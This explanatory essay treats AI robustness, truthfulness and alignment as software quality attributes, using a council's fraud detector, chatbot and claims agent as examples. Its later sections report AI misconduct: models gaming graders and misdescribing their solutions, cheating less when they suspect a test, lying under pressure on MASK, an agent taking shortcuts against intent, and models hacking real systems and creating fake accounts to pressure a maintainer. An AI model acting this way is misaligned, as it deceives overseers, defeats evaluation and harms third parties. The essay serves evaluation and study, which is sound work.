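This is because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small shift leaves the old and new clouds mostly overlapping. The leading answer can therefore lose only a limited share of the vote. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most. In the two-class case, the leading answer's share under that classifier after a shift of length d is Φ(z(pA) − d/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above one half while d is below s × z(pA), which again gives 0.64.

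Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes in the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one pixel value by about 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about five steps each. An attacker who changes every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image equally can change each by less than half a step.

The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel usually changes it by far more than 0.64. For the same reason, the guarantee mostly does not cover rotation, rain or a different camera. Cohen and colleagues proved that the two probabilities alone are not enough to guarantee a larger radius, because for any change beyond the radius, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

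The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if the supplier delivers the original, which is faster because it runs once per image.

The probabilities are estimates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If 90,000 of those copies get the same answer, the program must use a conservative estimate of about 0.897 for pA, which lowers the radius to 0.63.

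The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so the answer can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that calls every picture a car has pA = 1, so the formula gives an infinite radius.

### Reworded prompts and current models

A pixel radius doesn't help measure a chatbot's robustness, because the likely change is that somebody asks the same thing in different words. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, tested how 18 recent models handle such changes. They wrote 136 simple questions that people can usually answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They added three variants of each by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of the picture. Each model answered all 544 prompts six times.

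The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only about 60% of the time. The models did much better than that because their failures cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Buyers will care about these inconsistent results, but they aren't a robustness problem in the sense of ISO/IEC 25059,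 because the circumstances didn't change between tries.

The variants don't always have the same correct answer as the original question, so this test differs from a test of local robustness. Because it checks whether each answer is correct, it is closer to the definition of robustness in ISO/IEC 25059 than a smoothing radius is.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a small group of earlier models had failed, so the 86% is not an estimate for everyday questions. The comparison with people is also incomplete. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but each person had one attempt and didn't see the variants, so nobody knows how they would do on 16 tries.

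### Whether one kind of robustness implies another

*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that a model's success on one wording of a question is weak evidence that it will handle the next. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of prompts correctly on all four tries. If its failures on the four versions of each question were unrelated, it would pass all four versions in 0.938⁴ = 77% of families. It actually passed 80.5%, so failing one version made failure on the others only slightly more likely. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 failures in 108 tries, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three versions combined.

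Improvements on one type of task don't reliably carry over to others either. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning before answering, its consistency score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about pictures.

Random noise and adversarial input are more closely connected, since smoothing turns resistance to noise into guaranteed resistance to adversarial input. However, the guarantee covers only much smaller changes. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with s = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, measured in the same way as the radius. If a classifier gives the same answer for 90% of these heavily altered copies, smoothing guarantees resistance to deliberate changes only up to a radius of 0.64, about 300 times smaller. The actual resistance may be greater, but the noise test can't show that.

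Neither work compares all four kinds of change on the same models, but their evidence is enough to doubt a supplier's claim of general robustness when the supplier has tested only one kind.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Smoothing shows how the trade-off that ISO/IEC 25059 acknowledges can arise. More noise allows a larger radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. These are Cohen and colleagues' results from 2019 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

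| Noise s | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius R | Accuracy guaranteed within R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The last column counts only images that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which the guarantee extends at least that far. Ordinary accuracy falls by 23 points from the first row to the last.

Researchers have disagreed about whether such losses are unavoidable or come from the methods. One way to reduce them is to mix a robust classifier with a more accurate one. The formula in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) shows what the mixture does to the guarantee. If the robust classifier has weight a, the radius becomes

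R = (s/2)(z(a·pA) − z(a·pB + 1 − a))

because in the worst case the accurate classifier puts all its weight behind the wrong answer. With a = 0.8 and the earlier numbers, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.29. With equal weights there is no guarantee left. Mixing lets a developer choose a better compromise, but the guarantee still pays for it.

The accuracy figures from 2019 are outdated, and a classifier that handles noise better would lose less accuracy. The formulas are theorems and still hold, but they apply to one family of methods and don't prove that every robust system must be less accurate.

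For reworded prompts, the results from 2026 show no sign of a trade-off. The models with the best single-try scores in *Humanity's First Exam* were generally also the most consistent. However, Kelly and colleagues cite research by Rabanser and others (2026) on AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, in which consistency and robustness had improved more slowly than accuracy. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on the kind of change and the method of defence, and a buyer should ask for accuracy and robustness figures from the same version of the model.

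### Robustness in the council's contract

The quality-model method works reasonably well for robustness once the parties have agreed on a threat set, meaning a list of the changes that the system must withstand and the size of each. For the fraud detector it might look like this:

| Change | Size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rents mistyped by up to 5% | Recall falls by no more than 2 percentage points |
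| Shift | Claims made on the new online form | Recall of at least 75% |
| Evasion | A claimant alters any two answers on the form | At least 60 of the 80 frauds caught in the original test are still caught |

Two evaluators could run these tests and get comparable results, provided they also agreed on how to search for the best two answers to alter. The first and third tests reuse the same frauds in altered form, so the council can count how many go undetected because of the change, without the extra uncertainty of comparing two different samples.

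A single robustness score would lose this information. Suppose one detector loses 1 point of recall under noise, 1 under the shift and 40 under evasion, while another loses 14 under each. Both lose 14 points on average. The first would suit a council that reads meters, where nobody gains by fooling the model. It is a poor choice for housing benefit, because the people it is meant to catch have the most reason to fill in the form in ways that evade it.

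The council will have to keep adding to the list, because fraudsters learn which answers lead to an investigation, and the contract probably won't cover their next trick. ISO/IEC's draft provides for deriving new test conditions from failures in the field, so whenever investigators find a fraud that the detector missed, they should work out what the claimant changed and add it to the next test.

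## Truthfulness as a quality attribute

Suppose a council adds a chatbot to its website to answer residents' questions about benefits, bins and council tax. A robustness test can show that the chatbot gives the same answer however a resident words the question, but the council also needs the answer to be true. Neither ISO/IEC 25010 nor ISO/IEC 25059 has a sub-characteristic called truthfulness, so an evaluator would have to fit it under an existing heading.

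Functional correctness covers only part of truthfulness. A false answer is an incorrect result, but "I don't know" isn't a correct result either, so a chatbot that invents an appeal deadline and one that says it doesn't know the deadline fail equally. The definition also doesn't cover how certain the answer sounded, or whether the model had the right answer available and gave a different one.

Transparency in ISO/IEC 25059 concerns information about the system, so although it sounds closer to truthfulness, it does not cover whether a chatbot's answers to residents' questions about the world are true. A supplier that publishes accurate figures on how often its chatbot makes things up is being transparent, but that does not make the chatbot more truthful.

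Freedom from risk, a characteristic in the quality-in-use model, covers the case where a council's chatbot gives the wrong deadline and someone loses her benefit. It doesn't cover false statements that harm nobody, and it depends on the readers as much as on the chatbot. If the council hired a clerk to check every answer, the risk would fall, but the chatbot would be no more truthful.

The council could instead add truthfulness as a separate characteristic, but it would have to define the word, which covers at least four properties.

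### One question answered four ways

A resident asks how long she has to appeal against a housing benefit decision. The right answer is one month. An evaluator asks four chatbots her question, then asks each one again several times in a neutral setting, where the instructions don't favour any answer.

| Answer to the resident | Answers in the neutral setting | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "One month." | One month, every time | Accurate and honest |
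| "Three months, definitely." | Three months, every time | Inaccurate and overconfident, but honest |
| "I don't know. Please ask the benefits office." | A different period each time | Abstains, with good reason |
| "Two weeks." | One month, every time | Inaccurate and dishonest |

A statement is factually accurate if it is true. A chatbot is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Good abstention means declining to answer when the answer would probably be wrong. A chatbot is honest if its statements match what the model represents as true, and the neutral answers are evidence of what that is.

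"Three months" and "two weeks" are both wrong and stated confidently, so the resident can't tell an honest mistake from a possible deception. The supplier needs to know the difference because the chatbot that answers "three months" needs better information, while the one that answers "two weeks" may have instructions to keep appeals down. An answer can also be accurate but dishonest. This would happen if a chatbot's neutral answer was three months but it told residents one month, the correct figure, to hurry them along.

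Calibration does not show in a single answer. An evaluator has to group many answers by their stated confidence and compare each group with its results, for example by calculating

E = Σₖ (nₖ/N) |accₖ − confₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N the total, accₖ the share that are right and confₖ the stated confidence. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, then 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A chatbot that attached 68% confidence to all 100 answers and got the same 68 right would have a perfect error of zero, but its confidence would be no help in deciding which answers to check.

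### Scoring 100 questions

Suppose two models take a test of 100 factual questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Model B answers 50 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines the other 45.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers / all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Right answers / questions attempted | 60% | 91% |
| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 100% | 10% |
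| Net score: right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 45 |

A is better on accuracy and B is better on the other measures, so the council's choice depends on how heavily it penalises a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −L, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 50 − 5L. The two scores are equal when L is 10/35, or about 0.29.

A benefits clerk who uses the chatbot to find a page of the rules loses little from a wrong answer, because she sees the mistake when she opens the page. With L = 0.1, A scores 56 and B scores 49.5. A resident who misses an appeal deadline because of a wrong answer may lose far more than she would have gained from a right one. With L = 9, A scores −300 and B scores 5. The council could sensibly use A in the office and B on its website.

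The share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly can worsen when a model improves. Suppose B's developer teaches it the answers to 40 of the 45 questions it declined. It now gets 90 right and 5 wrong and declines 5. Its score on this measure worsens from 10% to 50%, although it makes the same five mistakes and answers 40 more questions correctly.

### Current results on AA-Omniscience

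The firm Artificial Analysis calls this measure the "hallucination rate" and publishes it for leading models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident. Another AI model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rate is the number of incorrect responses divided by the number of all responses that weren't fully correct.

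These are results that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from the firm's November post "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", and the Claude figure from its October post "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...". The effort settings differ, which may account for some of the gap. Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined or partly answered the rest, so the figure doesn't mean that most of its answers are false.

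In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that out of 100 questions, Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Carbon and Opus differ in the same way as models B and A, but by less. By the same arithmetic as before, Opus is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

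Rankings on the two measures often differ. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ranked first for accuracy and for the net score but 15th for hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that was not among the leaders for accuracy, had the lowest hallucination rate in the Artificial Analysis results, at 1%. A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in 2025.

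Models have improved a great deal since then. *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, in The Decoder, reported that the best net score at launch was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and that Gemini 3 Pro soon raised it to 13. Carbon's score of 54 is on a harder set, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain the scores, because results on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models.

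The council should still be careful about using these figures to choose a chatbot for its website. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that leading models found difficult, and residents mostly ask easier ones. The test also covers the model alone, whereas the council's chatbot could search the council's own pages. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% on factual questions without search and 77.7% with it, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. Search therefore narrowed the gap between them from 25 points to fewer than five.

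### Does grading reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that one reason models guess is that their developers grade them like exam candidates. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

The argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training data. A model can learn that a sentence about a birthday ends in a date without learning which date is right. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that the model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

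Later training could teach the model to decline instead. But if a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave a little. A developer who uses these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the version that guesses.

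They propose stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, the figure used above for residents. Testing at several values of t would also show whether a model can adjust its caution to the size of the penalty.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 5 to 28 per 100 questions. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained net score, so a developer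 who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four models.

When the questions stated the scoring rule, all four models scored better with the safeguard at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers changed the safeguard for that case. The model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, so it no longer gave up any guesses. The results at penalties of 3 and 9 are more informative. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question, even though the prompt stated the penalty for a mistake.

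Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so ordinary tests are closer to real use. The resident won't tell the chatbot that she needs to be 90% sure. The council could put the threshold in the chatbot's standing instructions, but the results at high penalties suggest that the council would need to check whether the chatbot applies it.

A different reply is that benchmarks are only one of the incentives to guess. Developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. It also argues that AI judges make the problem worse. If the paper is right, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

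The AA-Omniscience results also count against a strong version of the argument. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all compete on leaderboards that reward accuracy, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. The incentive is probably real, since the arithmetic behind it is hard to dispute, but it evidently leaves developers a lot of freedom. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

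### From TruthfulQA to MASK

Researchers have found honesty harder to test than guessing. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, measures "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that a model repeats because people often write them, such as common misconceptions. At the time, larger models did worse because they had picked up more of them, and the three researchers thought building bigger models was unlikely to solve the problem.

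Even larger models later reversed the trend. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that truthfulness tests of this kind mostly measure accuracy. A developer could therefore present a more knowledgeable model as a more honest one. *TruthfulQA* had warned that a strong score doesn't imply truthfulness in a specialised domain, which would include housing benefit.

MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is meant to separate honesty from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. Each has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate the answer. In some examples, the instructions privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else.

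If the prompt doesn't supply the fact, the tester also asks about it three times in neutral terms, and adds two related questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers are consistent, MASK treats them as the model's belief. An AI judge extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts.

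The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie, which has the same form as the payroll formula, 1 − A/B. Among the ten models Ren and colleagues highlight, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Scores have since risen, and by October 2026 the best models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard scored just over 96%, while the weakest scored in the low forties. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report uses separate tests for factual hallucinations and false premises in addition to MASK, so at least one developer already treats these properties as distinct.

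The link between honesty and model size may also be weakening. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's seven new test runs, reports that most of the new models still follow the old trend, but two, which it doesn't name, are much more honest than their size would predict.

A model can score high without telling the truth under pressure, because evading the question or having no consistent belief counts as not lying. According to Scale Labs, these cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that told the truth in 66 of 100 examples, evaded 30 and lied in 4 would score 96%, and one that evaded all 100 would score 100%. The council had the same problem with the fraud detector that never flagged anything.

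### What a lie means for a model

A model's "belief" is a scoring convention, and MASK's convention works fairly well. Its automatic verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched the automatic verdict in 83.6% of cases.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that MASK checks only one proposition per example, while models often lie about something else in the same response. An AI judge that read the whole transcript frequently found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. The paper considers this less serious for comparing models, which is MASK's main use.

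The other gap concerns role-play. About half of MASK's disinformation prompts directly ask for a falsehood, and a model that complies may be following instructions. The falsehood would still matter to anyone who reads it, but writing it on request differs from misleading the user. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently states without an incentive to lie, and counts it as a lie when another persona contradicts that belief. Evaluators can apply this rule consistently, but it would also count an actor playing a flat-earther as lying.

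A model's MASK score also doesn't reliably predict other kinds of deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but was about average as an impostor, and the researchers don't claim that MASK predicts success in the game. This is unsurprising, since a model can bluff well in a game and still refuse to mislead a customer.

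xAI has already set a threshold for MASK, as one would for a measure in a quality model. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's limit on dishonest responses was 50%. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that it intended the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

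That reason has some merit, because SQuaRE also lets the intended use determine which properties matter. But xAI gave it after the model had failed. If coding models don't need to pass, the framework should have exempted them before anyone ran the test. A buyer should also check for revisions, because xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists MASK among the results that the company corrected five days after publication.

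### Questions with an answer key

The quality-model method works well for accuracy and abstention when each question has one short answer that both parties accept. The council could write 400 questions from its own rules, agree on the answers with the supplier, and set separate limits for wrong answers and declined questions. It would have to update the answer key whenever the rules changed, such as when a new council tax rate took effect in April.

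The council could test abstention by adding questions that have no true answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so any details a model supplies must be invented. It also found that models behave similarly on real but rare concepts. The council could invent 200 benefits and ask the chatbot how to claim them. If the chatbot described 10 of them as real, the fabrication rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%.

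Calibration also suits the method, provided the chatbot states its confidence as a number. Most residents would find that odd, so the council might do better to set a penalty for wrong answers and test whether the chatbot declines to answer when it should.

Even accuracy is hard to measure in longer answers, because the evaluator has to choose what to count. Suppose a chatbot writes letters that each contain 20 factual claims, and each claim has an independent 98% chance of being true. The chatbot scores 98% if the evaluator counts true claims, but only 67% if she counts letters without an error. Disputed questions, such as whether the council's housing policy is fair, have no answer key. AA-Omniscience requires a single correct answer and MASK excludes subjective or widely debated matters, so neither benchmark measures how a model handles disputed questions.

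Honesty fits the method least well. An evaluator can compare models on a fixed set of pressure prompts, but the score doesn't show that a chatbot is honest beyond those prompts. The method also assumes that a model's neutral answers are sincere, which a model that deceives its evaluators could exploit. The council can at least test the pressure from its own standing instructions by asking the chatbot its 400 questions with and without them and comparing the answers. If the chatbot gives an appeal deadline of one month in one case and two weeks in the other, the council should start by rewriting its instructions.

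## Alignment as a quality attribute

Suppose the council replaces its chatbot with an agent, a model that can carry out a task in several steps. The agent reads benefit claims, writes to claimants and updates their records. The head of benefits tells it to clear a backlog of 600 claims by Friday. It meets the deadline, but it closes 140 claims that lack a document instead of writing to ask for it. Nobody has told it not to do this, and it makes no false statement and breaks no written rule, but it doesn't do what the head of benefits wanted.

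This is a failure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended" and respects its limits. Neither ISO/IEC 25010 nor 25059 has a characteristic for alignment, so an evaluator would have to cover it under the existing headings.

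### The nearest headings in the standards

| Attribute | What an evaluator can check in the agent | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional appropriateness | Its functions help staff to process claims | How it clears a backlog when the quick way and the right way differ |
| User controllability | A clerk can reopen a closed claim in time | What it does with claims that no clerk looks at |
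| Intervenability | An operator can switch it off before it causes harm | Whether the operator will see any reason to |
| Safety | It stays within its permitted operations and warns of hazards | Harmful actions that its permissions allow |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | It limits harm to claimants, such as unfair treatment | Whether it would take the same shortcut in another task |

Functional appropriateness comes closest because it concerns whether a product's functions help people achieve their objectives. But the ISO/IEC definition covers only specified objectives, and the only objective the head of benefits specified was an empty backlog. Intervenability wouldn't have helped either. The off switch worked all week, but the operator didn't use it because he or she was pleased to see the backlog fall.

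The five attributes cover what the agent can do and what people can do about it, but not what it tends to pursue when its instructions don't address a situation or nobody is checking. Safety researchers call these tendencies propensities. Their omission hardly matters for payroll software, because a programmer wrote a rule, right or wrong, for each case.

### Where the instructions run out

If the council forbade the agent to close incomplete claims, the agent might write to the 140 claimants, give them an hour to reply, and close the claims as abandoned. A rule against short deadlines would leave other shortcuts. Kuwajima and colleagues could make up for the missing specification of a pedestrian by agreeing on a set of test images, but a pedestrian detector only has to decide whether somebody is there. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible paths through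 a task, and no test set will contain more than a tiny share of them.

Developers have responded by writing down how they want their models to behave in general. OpenAI's public document is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI sets firm limits only where people need protection.

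A document like this makes parts of alignment testable. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the revision added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. This principle covers how the agent behaves when someone tries to use the council's off switch, which is separate from intervenability, or whether the switch works. The council could have clerks tell the agent to stop in the middle of 100 tasks, some of them nearly finished, and count how often it takes another action before stopping. If it does so four times, the failure rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%.

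The Spec also discourages telling people what they want to hear. A clerk could test for this by asking the agent to judge the same draft letter twice, presented once as the clerk's own work and once as a colleague's, and comparing the answers. Two evaluators could run either test and get similar numbers, which is the purpose of the quality-model method.

The hard cases are less testable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a reader, or a model, what to do when considerations conflict. A model could score very well on a test built from them and still close the 140 claims, because there the instruction to be quick conflicted with the claimants' interests. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the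 Spec. That admission counts in the Spec's favour, because OpenAI could make it only after writing down what it wanted.

### Rewarding the appearance of success

Developers train agents by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader accepts. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, and it can usually check only part of what happened. Suppose an agent that does a task properly succeeds 70% of the time, while a shortcut that only looks like success gets past the grader 85% of the time. If each accepted attempt earns one point, the shortcut averages 0.85 points and doing the task properly averages 0.70, so training will favour the shortcut. To reverse this, the developer would have to catch more than 30% of the shortcuts, up from 15%.

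If the developer then tests the agent with the same kind of grader, the agent will appear to have improved. The fraud detector had a similar problem, because it was both trained and tested on the investigators' labels. But the detector could only repeat the investigators' mistakes, whereas an agent can also write a convincing report of work it didn't do.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a case of this. The researcher ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating and found almost no cheating on most of them. Where the automatic graders did report some, the model's own account was so plausible that the graders seemed to be at fault. On closer inspection, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions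 did. The post calls the work, which took a couple of days, "very tentative". Still, a careful reader nearly threw out correct verdicts because of what the model wrote, and a busy benefits clerk would probably do worse.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the supplier runs the council's agent through 3,000 simulated claims and it never closes one wrongly. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 0.05:

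p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

So the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. A council with 10,000 claims a month would average no more than about ten wrongful closures a month, which the clerks could correct.

For rarer and more serious failures, 3,000 trials are too few. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester who ran 3,000 trials would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one case.

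More trials would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help with the assumption behind the formula. It contains a single p, so it applies to the council's real claims only if the agent behaves the same way with real claims as it does in the test. Suppose instead that the agent recognises some of the trials as tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the remaining trials carry any information about real use, and the bound weakens:

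| Trials that the agent recognises | Informative trials | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 43% | 1,710 | 0.18% |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If the agent recognises every trial, the supplier could run 30 million and the last row would be the same.

The 96% comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. It is the share of cases in a pre-release test in which a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. (Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions.) *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon also showed such awareness, writing in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. But a model can consider that it might be in a test, dismiss the idea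 and carry on as before, so the 2.5% bound is pessimistic.

The 43% figure is closer to what the table needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) attributes it to Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator reviewed each transcript using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

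cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report how awareness changed the choices, or by how much. This is a fair complaint. Without the direction and size of the effect, nobody can correct the failure rate for it, and the second row of the table is only an illustration.

### Better behaved, or worse?

peralice measured the effect directly in one of the tempting tasks. The researcher ran it with and without an opening line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

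| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 27 points |

If ordinary tests were as easy to recognise as a test containing that line, a tester would report 7% for Fable 5.2 while its users got 34%. However, the result covers only one environment, and the line may work partly as an instruction. Similarly, a new clerk told that the manager is measuring behaviour this week will take more care without intending to deceive.

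The last column could serve as a quality measure. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested, and Anthropic asks for this consistency in the document that sets out Claude's values. By this measure Fable 5.1 is the better model, although it cheated more in both conditions. Robustness in ISO/IEC 25059 has the same weakness, so for either measure a buyer would need both failure rates as well as the difference.

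Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm followed.

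Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so we can't assume it would behave well towards people it knows to be real. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

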